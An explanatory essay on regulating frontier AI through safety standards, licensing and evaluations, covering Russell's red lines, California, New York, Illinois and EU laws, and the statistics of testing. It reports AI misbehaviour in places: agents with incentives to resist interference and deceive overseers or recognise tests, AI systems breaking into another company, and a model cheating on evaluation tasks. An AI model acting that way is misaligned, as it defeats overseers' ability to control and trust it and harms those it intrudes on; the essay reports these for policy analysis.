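# Regulating advanced AI through design standards and oversight institutions: what such rules can and cannot guarantee

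## The proposal and the kinds of guarantee

Regulating advanced AI through safety standards means treating the most capable AI models roughly as governments already treat aircraft, nuclear reactors and medicines. A company would have to show that its model meets stated requirements, a competent body would check this, and a model that failed would stay off the market. The rules would apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The company or other body that trains such a model is its developer. The idea has support from academic researchers, legislators and, in 2026, the heads of some of the companies that would have to comply. Much of the disagreement among supporters is about what a developer should have to show and what can be concluded once it has done so.

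### Russell's version

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the leading AI textbook, made the case for AI safety standards to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. His *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* lists technologies that governments regulate with reasonable success: nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches. Food safety experts had assured him that far more rules govern sandwiches than AI systems. He argued that in all these areas the provider must demonstrate that a product meets specified safety criteria before anyone deploys or sells it. "If that's not possible, so be it," he added. One objection is that such a burden of proof amounts to a ban. *Affirmative safety* (2024), which applies the same idea to AI, describes this burden as normal in high-risk industries with mature risk management, where manufacturers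 must show that their activities keep risks below an acceptable level.

An aircraft maker can carry the burden because its engineers designed the aircraft part by part and can calculate how the parts will behave together. Developers instead produce frontier models through training, which makes an immense number of small adjustments to a neural network's billions or trillions of parameters. Russell told the senators that researchers can inspect the result but largely cannot understand it. A regulator therefore cannot yet impose a design standard, a rule about how developers must build a system, like those for standard reactor designs, because nobody has a template with known safety properties. Russell also conceded that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten human survival.

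That left Russell with a performance standard, a rule about what a system must or must not do, however its developer built it. He proposed a short list of forbidden behaviours, including self-replication, "cyberinfiltration" of other computer systems and defamation of real people. A system that did any of these would be taken off the market at once, and its provider possibly fined. He said explicitly that staying within these limits is necessary for safety but not sufficient, because a model could obey them all and still do harm. He also expected that developers would have to fund research into making their models predictable in order to meet the rules, an effect that may matter more than the list itself.

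The July testimony said little about what a developer would have to show about each behaviour before release. The *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum that December, was more demanding. It argued that because "safe" is too vague a requirement, regulators should at minimum require proofs that a system will not do certain obviously unacceptable things.

Russell and eight co-authors revisited the list in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which separates limits on what people may do with AI from limits on what an AI system may do, whoever asked for it. Under the second kind, for instance, an AI agent must not spy through webcams, even to help satisfy a legitimate request. They say a good red line is clear, prohibits something nearly everyone finds unacceptable, and applies equally everywhere. Several of their own candidates don't meet these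 criteria. Defamation law varies between countries, and whether advice helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction depends on what that person already knows. Russell and his co-authors stressed that listing a red line did not mean advocating it as law. They did want compliance to be hard, requiring much more than a simple filter on a model's output, because an easy red line would do nothing for safety engineering.

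The idea has support outside the United States. In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a statement published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the signatories asked that developers satisfy regulators on red lines before deployment and, for the most advanced models, also during training. By September 2026 the public debate had shifted to whether developers should slow down, as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed. Russell objected to this framing. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compared slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60, and asked instead for "a barrier across the track" that opens only to a developer that has demonstrated the necessary safety properties. He interpreted Amodei's essay as a call for such a barrier too.

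In practice the barrier would probably be a licence, which is official permission that a developer must get before training or releasing a model. Russell's 2023 testimony calls the licensing of providers, along with the registration of hardware, software and possibly large training runs, a prerequisite for effective regulation. He did not think licensing had to be onerous. A restaurant in the United States needs about ten permits to open, and about 50,000 new restaurants open every year.

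### Three building blocks

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) approaches regulation through institutions. The paper has 24 listed authors, including several from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though it notes that being listed does not imply agreement with every claim. It starts with three problems that make frontier models hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go undetected; a developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is widely used; and models can spread quickly, beyond the reach of the developer's safeguards.

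The paper therefore proposes three building blocks. The first is a process for setting standards and revising them as the technology changes. The second is visibility for regulators into what developers are doing, through registration, reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers. The third is a way to secure compliance. The options range from voluntary certification, which the paper expects to be insufficient, through a supervisory authority that can identify and punish breaches, to licences for deploying frontier models and perhaps for developing them. The paper warns that regulation could get the balance wrong by stifling innovation or by moving too slowly to keep pace with the technology.

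Unlike Russell's standards, the ones that Anderljung and colleagues would begin with are process standards, which are rules about how a developer must manage risk. Developers should assess risks using evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They should let outside experts examine the model, base decisions about whether and how to release it on the assessed risk, and keep monitoring it after release. Much of the work under such rules goes into a safety framework, the developer's own written plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models.

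An inspector can check fairly easily whether a developer carried out a risk assessment, but establishing that a model will never copy itself is much harder. The easier check covers only the developer's conduct, though, and a developer could follow every step with care and still release a dangerous model because the assessment missed something. Russell's red lines address what the public worries about, but they require evidence that may not exist.

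### Five links

A regulatory regime needs five things, whatever kind of standard it uses: a rule, evidence that a developer meets the rule, someone who checks the evidence, a consequence for failure, and a definition of who is covered. Strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. In July 2023 the major AI companies announced voluntary commitments that named several unacceptable behaviours. As Russell pointed out to the Senate, the companies undertook only to "give significant attention" to them. The commitments covered the subject matter of a rule but included no standard of evidence and no penalty.

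The building blocks proposed by Anderljung and colleagues fit the chain fairly well. Standard-setting produces the rule, visibility gives the checker evidence, and the means of ensuring compliance provide the consequence. The checker may be a regulator or an auditor, meaning an outside body that checks a developer's claims or its compliance with a rule or plan.

Both proposals give the boundary less attention, and they draw it differently. Russell's basic requirements would bind all AI systems. Anderljung and colleagues would cover only foundation models (models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety, and they admit that this definition is too imprecise for a statute. As a first approximation, they suggest looking at models trained with a very large amount of computation. Lawmakers call such a line a compute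 threshold, meaning an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. Anderljung and colleagues note that better data or better algorithms can produce a leading model with less computation, which weakens this measure. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, also make the boundary harder to enforce, since the developer no longer controls the copies. Russell's December 2023 statement proposes that every copy register itself and carry code that lets a regulator shut it down.

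One requirement on Russell's lists, that a model acting on the internet must not enter computer systems without authorisation, shows how the links depend on each other. It became a practical concern in 2026 when, as Russell recounted to NDTV, OpenAI lost control of AI systems that broke into another company, Hugging Face, and stole information. The same year, according to Gilman in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, three days after its release because tests had shown it was capable of cyberattacks. The requirement is clearer than most because "authorisation" already has a meaning in computing and in law. Evidence is harder to provide because it has to cover networks and tasks that the model has not yet encountered. The checker needs access to records of what the model did, and the consequence has to be large enough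 to matter to a very rich company. The boundary may be the weakest link, because a barrier at the point of release does not cover models still in training or testing, which can also break into other people's computers.

### Four kinds of guarantee

A system can be safe without anyone having good grounds to say so. The kind of regulation Russell wants is concerned with those grounds, for which he uses various terms: "demonstrate rigorously", "proofs" and "cast-iron guarantees". The World Economic Forum article calls for high-confidence guarantees and describes formal proof as the gold standard for software, but allows that other approaches are possible. In this debate, "guarantee" refers to at least four different things.

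The strongest kind of guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, which is an exact statement in mathematics or code of what counts as safe behaviour. Proving this about a computer system is called formal verification. The proof guarantees its conclusion only if its stated assumptions are true. For example, trying all 1,000 settings of a three-wheel bicycle lock is certain to open it only if the lock is not jammed.

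A statistical bound uses a sample to put an upper limit on the estimated failure rate. Suppose a factory tests 300 fuses drawn at random from a large batch and finds no faults. If 1% of the batch were faulty, a sample of that size would contain no faulty fuses only about 5% of the time, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is roughly 0.05. The factory can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. It cannot conclude that the rate is zero, and it cannot calculate a bound this way if someone chose the fuses by appearance instead of at random.

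A reasoned argument combines several kinds of evidence into a case that a competent reader can examine and attack. Safety engineers use a formal version called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The World Economic Forum article names the safety case as something regulators might require for certification. It also recommends built-in safeguards, like those in aviation and nuclear power, in case the argument turns out to be wrong.

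Institutional assurance is the promise that somebody will find and correct failures. For example, a driver whose car was built with a faulty brake can expect a recall notice. This assurance depends on inspectors, incident reports and the power to order repairs, and many failures can still occur under it. That is tolerable for most products, but the assurance is worth much less when the harm cannot be undone. This is why the World Economic Forum article questions whether penalties after the event would be enough for high-stakes uses of AI.

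All four kinds of guarantee hold only for a stated hazard, system, period and probability. The clean sample of fuses shows that this batch now survives the test current, with a fault rate no higher than 1%. It doesn't show how the fuses would fare in a damp cellar or in ten years, whether next month's batch is as good, or whether the fault rate is as low as one in a million. These limits matter sooner for frontier models than for fuses, because developers keep changing the models. Anderljung and colleagues observe that the risk from a model already in use can also shift as people find new ways to enhance it, and they would have the developer repeat the assessment when that happens. A proof needs a stated probability too, because its conclusion is certain only if its premises are true, and someone still has to judge how likely they are to hold.

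### How much risk is acceptable

A developer asked to show that a risk is low enough needs to know the threshold. In February 2026, Russell asked governments, through NDTV, to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Separate levels make sense because a tolerable rate of unwanted advertising would be far too high for reactor accidents.

Russell's figures come from reports of his public talks, and they do not quite agree. In *Germansplaining*, a column on a conference in Munich, Koch reports that Russell compared AI with nuclear power, where the public accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year. For human extinction, the tolerable figure might be one in 100 million, comparable to the risk from an asteroid. Some chief executives of AI companies acknowledge a risk nearer to one in ten, which leaves the industry "off by a factor of 10m". A month later, Mint's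 *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) gave his figure for European nuclear plants as one in 10 million a year. It also reported him saying that some companies speak publicly of a 10–20% risk of extinction while some of their engineers privately put it at 60 or 70%, and that the industry was off "by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

That last multiple does not follow from the nuclear figure beside it. If the acceptable risk is one in 10 million, a 10% risk is one million times too high and a 70% risk seven million times too high. Russell's range fits the figure of one in 100 million that he had used in Munich. A larger problem is that the comparison mixes two kinds of number. Engineers calculate a reactor's annual risk from the known behaviour of its parts, whereas the executives gave personal judgements with no period attached. If they mean a 10%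 chance spread over ten years, that is about 1% a year, and if the asteroid figure is also annual, the gap shrinks from ten million to about one million. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who was on the New Delhi panel, did not share the underlying estimate. She told Mint that she took the risks seriously but did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years".

Russell's complaint about the industry still holds, since a gap of a million is hardly more comfortable than a gap of ten million. But this does affect what a government could put into a rule. A threshold of one in 100 million is easy to legislate, but it binds nobody until there is an agreed way to tell whether a given model meets it, and no such method exists for loss of control over an AI system.

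### The law in late 2026

Parts of the chain are now law. The European Union and three US states have enacted binding rules for developers of frontier models, though the duties differ. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements with the companies, but its order against Fable 5 showed that it can intervene when it chooses to. Gilman reports that it lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Russell told Gilman that the White House had also begun talking quietly with the major developers about a regime like the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a medicine may be sold in the United States, and that such a conversation would have been unthinkable six months earlier.

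## What safety standards can require

The frontier AI laws that governments have passed since 2024 mostly require developers to write down how they will find and limit severe risks, and then to follow that plan. Few provisions specify how to build a model or forbid a model from doing any particular thing, so Russell's red lines are largely absent. This is partly for political reasons, but also because each kind of rule works only if regulators have knowledge that they often lack about frontier models.

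### Three types of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a company's activity into planning, acting and output, and classifies rules by the stage at which the government steps in. Design standards, which the paper calls technology-based, apply at the acting stage, and performance standards apply at the output stage. Process standards, which it calls management-based, apply at the planning stage and require the company to identify hazards, choose measures against them, write procedures and check that the procedures work.

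A regulator can use a performance standard only if it can measure the output, or something closely tied to it, at a tolerable cost. It can calculate carbon dioxide emissions, for example, from what goes into the process, without using a detector. A design standard requires the regulator to know which technology works. That is realistic when companies operate in much the same way and their technology is stable. In a varied or fast-changing industry, a prescribed device will suit some companies badly, and it removes their incentive to look for a better one. When the regulator can neither measure the result nor prescribe the method, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for process standards. The regulator still needs a general understanding of its goal and of what a competent plan contains.

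American meat inspection shows why a regulator might turn to process standards. Inspectors had long judged carcasses by "poke and sniff", which rarely reveals bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where they can control each hazard, and set a limit for each point. The plants choose the limits themselves and need no advance approval for their plans. But inspectors may read the plans and records and take their own samples, and a plant that ships contaminated meat has broken the rules even if its paperwork is good. The rules therefore combine a process standard with a performance standard.

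Frontier AI meets both conditions that favour process standards. First, a regulator cannot simply measure severe harms in advance, because they are rare and some may appear only after release. Second, although the leading developers use broadly similar methods, those methods change within months.

The requirement that a model must not enter computer systems without authorisation can take any of the three forms. A developer could satisfy each form, at least until release, and still put out a model that breaks into such systems.

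| Type of standard | The rule | How the harm could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The developer must send all of the model's internet traffic through a filter that admits only approved addresses. | The model uses an account on an approved site that it has no permission to use. |
| Performance | The model must not enter any system without its owner's authorisation, and must complete a set number of test tasks without doing so. | The model passes every test, then breaks into a system unlike any in the tests. The developer has now broken the rule, but the damage has occurred. |
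| Process | The developer must assess the risk of unauthorised entry, write a plan for limiting it, and follow the plan. | The developer follows the plan faithfully, but the plan underestimated the risk. |

A rule of any type can also be broad or specific. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, with a specific rule, such as a duty to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, and they suit a regulator who is unsure exactly what developers ought to do. Schuett and colleagues treat the two as ends of a scale, so a government can decide how specific to make each requirement and change that later.

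When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with the legislature to amend it.

### Design rules for advanced AI

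Nobody can yet specify how to build a safe model, so most proposed design rules concern the controls around it. The best-known attempt to put such controls into law was SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. The bill, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required a developer to have a working shutdown capability before it began to train a large model. The developer would have had to be able to stop the training, the model and every modified version under its control, and to write down the conditions in which it would do so.

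An inspector could use a drill to check that a developer is able to shut down its model. The drill would not show that anyone would notice a dangerous model in time, or that the developer would cut off its customers on suspicion alone. SB 1047 required developers to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and the decision to shut down becomes harder as an economy relies more on the model. The shutdown duty also covered only copies the developer controlled, so it did not apply to copies of an open-weight model that other people had already downloaded. Russell proposed putting shutdown code into every copy to close that gap.

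Securing a model's weights (its trained parameters) is a more familiar engineering problem. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model and can try to remove its safeguards. SB 1047 therefore required reasonable technical, administrative and physical protections before training started, including against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-resourced attackers. Regulators writing a design standard for this can draw on decades of work in computer security, and inspectors know how to check locks, access lists and logs. These measures don't prevent a model from causing harm while its rightful owner is running it.

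Safety standards can limit a model's access to tools and networks. A model that can only answer questions in a chat window has fewer ways to cause harm on its own than one that can browse the web, run programs and use a company's passwords. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, proposes basing the rules on the sequences of actions that agents take autonomously. Such a rule might require a person's approval after a certain number of steps, or before any step that a developer could not undo. SB 1047 did not go so far. It classed access to tools as a modification of the model and required developers to explain how their tests assessed the risks of such modifications. Firmer limits would make agents less useful to customers, who buy them because they can act without supervision. A person who has to approve hundreds of steps a day may also stop reading them.

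The most drastic design rule would prohibit a whole class of systems. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) focuses on long-term planning agents, which are designed to choose plans by how well they expect those plans to serve a goal over a long period. Because interference could keep such an agent from its goal, it would have an incentive to stop people from interfering and to deceive them about doing so.

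Cohen and colleagues base their case for a ban on a dilemma about testing whether an agent would escape human control if it could. Giving the agent a real opportunity to escape is dangerous, but a test without one is uninformative, since a capable agent may recognise that it has nothing to gain by misbehaving. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Cohen was a research fellow, therefore calls for rules that cover AI systems "that cannot be safely tested". Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

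A regulator can ban dangerous designs without knowing what a safe one looks like, but it must still be able to recognise a dangerous one. It has to decide how capable an agent must be to count as "sufficiently capable" and how long the "long term" is. Developers first train today's leading models to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks, to make them better agents. People who see the result as mainly an imitator of human writing will think the ban hardly applies to it, while those who think reinforcement learning produces a planner will want the ban to cover much of what the industry is building. The dilemma about testing also depends on the agent being able to tell a test from real use, which researchers can at least partly investigate for each model.

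All of these rules could be worth having, but no known design is enough to make a general-purpose model safe. In Kraus's interview *Michael K. Cohen on Regulating*, Cohen said that researchers don't adequately understand how to make this category of agents safe. Schuett and colleagues likewise assume that many safety practices for frontier AI are at an early stage. A developer, unlike an aircraft maker, cannot work out how the whole system will behave from its parts (a shutdown switch, a network filter, secure weights). Each measure blocks one route to harm or limits the damage, and a regulator who required all of them would still need other evidence about the model itself.

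### What the laws demand

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets the main safety duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. Developers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article does not specify which evaluations are good enough or how far developers must reduce a risk.

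In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can sign and use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and analyses at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then reports on the model to the Commission's AI Office. The developer also defines how much of each risk it will accept and commits not to proceed with a model that exceeds that level. The AI Office can question the levels that the developer proposes, but it doesn't set them itself, as Russell wanted governments to do.

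California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) reproduces the ten topics the framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the measures that follow, security for unreleased weights, and the use of models inside the company. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic. For instance, it must describe its approach to third-party assessments of its models, but the act does not set a minimum number of assessments or specify what they should examine.

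When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played in them. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it has followed its framework. The legislature's findings describe a fairly modest aim of increasing transparency, and add that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

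SB 53 also limits which risks the plan must cover. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A plan can therefore omit a foreseeable cyberattack that would do $900 million of damage and hurt nobody, and still comply.

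New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes its central duty for large developers as establishing and publishing safety protocols. Governor Hochul signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiations with Hochul removed that prohibition. The final wording is still somewhat stricter than California's, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the risks.

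Illinois was the third state to enact such a law. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The framework duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's ten topics almost word for word. That duty and a new duty to hire an independent auditor both begin on 1 January 2028. The three states' laws mainly require developers to have a plan. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that these laws in effect set a national standard, because the leading developers will operate in all three states.

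### How firmly a plan binds

A law can require a company to plan without requiring much else. Massachusetts makes firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals write plans for using less, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that the firms don't have to carry out the plans and the public cannot read them. SB 53 is stricter, requiring a developer to publish its framework and comply with it. *AI at the Frontier* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025) notes that a developer that breaches its own framework can face a civil penalty.

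SB 1047 would also have required a written plan, specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. But it would have gone further by imposing some duties that did not depend on the plan, so a developer could have followed its own plan fully and still broken the law. A developer would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not have released a model if such a risk remained.

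Nobody knows how demanding a duty of reasonable care would have been in practice. Courts have long judged whether a driver or a surgeon took reasonable care by comparing the defendant with other competent drivers or surgeons. To judge the developer of a frontier model, they would have had only a handful of rival developers for comparison, all unsure how to control their own models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that developers should adopt safety protocols. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards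 even to basic functions. In his view, any framework had to rest on evidence and keep pace with the technology.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, and SB 53 was intended to implement its recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the new bill as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". SB 53 drops the general duty of reasonable care, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the shutdown requirement. These changes are hard to read as a direct answer to the veto message, because the bill still covers only models above a compute threshold, the feature Newsom had criticised at most length.

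In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the most capable models may come from less careful companies. But the same argument applies to any promise a company makes alone that could put it behind its competitors, and the pressure to abandon the promise will be greatest when those competitors are close.

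SB 53 would not have prevented the change even if the pledge had been part of Anthropic's framework under the act. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission, and the act sets no standard for judging the justification. A developer could even release a model under a weakened framework and publish the justification afterwards, as long as it met the deadline. SB 1047 would also have allowed developers to modify their plans, but its duty of reasonable care would have applied to whatever they did next.

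The law makes it harder to abandon a commitment in secret. Employees, journalists and customers can compare the old text with the new one, and a developer that claims to follow rules it has dropped risks a penalty for a misleading statement. Of the four kinds of guarantee, this is a weak form of institutional assurance. Outsiders have no assurance that a company will maintain its standards, but they will probably learn if it lowers them and may then put pressure on it.

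### Technical standards in Europe

The European Union planned to use technical standards to define more firmly what some duties require. These duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. The AI Act states the duties in general terms and leaves the detail to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

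A joint committee writes the drafts. National standards bodies send experts, many of whom work for companies with an interest in the outcome, and the committee tries to reach consensus. The national bodies then comment and vote. If the European Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the legal duties the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that it meets those duties.

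The committee missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the standards. It had begun work before legislators settled the text of the Act, and hundreds of experts needed time to agree. The subject was also unusual for the experts, because existing international standards on AI deal mainly with risks to the organisation that uses it, while the Act is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Engineers know how to test whether a helmet will crack, but it is less obvious how to test whether recruitment software treats applicants fairly. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the process by allowing a draft that did well in the first vote to skip the final one.

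The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Legislators moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay was understandable, because companies could hardly prepare for an inspection before the criteria were finished. But it also meant that a committee's slow work on those criteria had, in effect, postponed a law passed by an elected parliament.

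Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. The Code of Practice takes the place of a technical standard for frontier models until one exists. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. They took about ten months, working much faster than the standards committee, partly because the code leaves many of the hardest choices, including the acceptable level of risk, to the developers.

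### The case for process rules, and its weak point

Leaving choices to developers has advantages. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a company usually knows more about its own hazards than the government does, and that managers are more likely to follow rules they consider reasonable. Companies can also try different measures and find better ones. A company required to study a risk may find cheap precautions that it would never have looked for otherwise, because it did not expect the search to be worth the expense. This flexibility matters a great deal for AI because the technology changes so fast. If a legislature had written the best tests of 2023 into a statute, developers would probably be running obsolete tests by now.

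Schuett and colleagues similarly recommend starting with high-level principles for frontier AI and adding more specific rules as knowledge improves. They say this advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. They also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so they want regulators and third parties to monitor closely how each developer applies the principles.

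The two remaining assumptions are harder to reconcile. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The comparison may well be right, but the regulator could still be bad at both. An official who has never trained a model would be at a disadvantage when assessing a company's 200-page account of its safety procedures. Schuett and colleagues therefore want governments to build regulatory capacity urgently. Without it, their approach would come close to letting developers assess their own compliance.

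The food comparison shows another weakness, in Coglianese and Lazer's assumption that a company can generally work out how to achieve the public goal more easily than the government can. A meat plant that has to control salmonella can look up the temperature that kills it, but an AI developer that has to prevent loss of control has no such figure. The developer knows its model better than any regulator does and may still not know how to make it safe. A process standard can make the developer search for an answer and record what it finds, which has some value, but it cannot make up for the missing knowledge.

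Experience with environmental regulation also suggests caution. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that such strategies can yield positive results, but are unlikely to yield results significant or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection. Environmental agencies at least have emission limits to fall back on if a company's plan fails. California and New York both considered a fallback for frontier AI, a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, but the laws they passed lack one.

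New York can still tighten its rules. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the amended RAISE Act gives broad rulemaking power to the state's Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers. The department could follow the path that Schuett and colleagues recommend, for example by specifying that "in detail" requires a list of tests or a minimum level of security, once experts agree on one. It would first need staff who can judge safety plans for frontier models, and developers will be competing to hire the same people.

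## What testing can show

A regulator that wants a more specific rule than the EU AI Act's general duty to evaluate models will probably start by naming the tests a developer must run. How much such rules achieve depends on what test results can show about a model that people will use in ways the testers never tried.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluator first chooses a hazard, then builds tasks that represent it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studies cyberattacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. As AISI's *Incident Report* explains, the model receives a challenge, such as finding protected data, and works on it alone over many steps. Other hazards are harder to turn into tasks, because a task needs an outcome that somebody can score.

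A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluator adds a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its interaction with them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does this. Its staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

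Finally, the evaluator compares the result with a threshold, often one from the developer's own safety framework. In June 2026, METR (2026) concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. But METR did not consider its own measurement robust, and it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well have been correct, but it was an expert judgement informed by tests. A regulator applying a rule that referred only to "the test result" would have had no clear result to use.

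### Ability and tendency

Some evaluations measure what a model can do, and others measure what it tends to do. To measure ability, evaluators try to get the best performance they can from the model. AISI, for example, switches off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and gives the model access to the open internet. A model that succeeds has the ability, but when a model fails, the evaluators may have chosen the wrong tools or stopped too early.

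To measure a tendency, evaluators watch what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave, and the results depend heavily on the situation. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat on its tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, but METR believes such rates also vary with the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions. A model therefore has no single cheating rate that a regulator could use.

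Tests of ability are more useful to a regulator while models are weak, because a model that cannot carry out an attack is safe in that respect whatever its tendencies. METR concentrated on ability in its work on GPT-5.6 Sol because it still considered ability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control. It expects alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match what people intend, to matter more as models improve. Once a model can break into computer systems, its developer can no longer argue that it is harmless because it is incapable, and must show that the model won't break into them or that something will stop it.

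### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction *p* of tasks, and that an evaluator gives it *n* tasks drawn independently from those it will meet in use. The probability that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, the evaluator looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

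Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and advised using it for series of more than 30 patients. For the 300 fuses discussed earlier, the rule gives 3/300, or 1%.

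To test the requirement that a model must not enter computer systems without authorisation, an evaluator might run 3,000 realistic tasks, three times as many as METR's test, and find no breach. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the breach rate of 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, that result is compatible with up to about 1,000 breaches a day. Lowering the bound to one breach a day would take three million runs without a breach, and lowering it to one a year would take about 1.1 billion.

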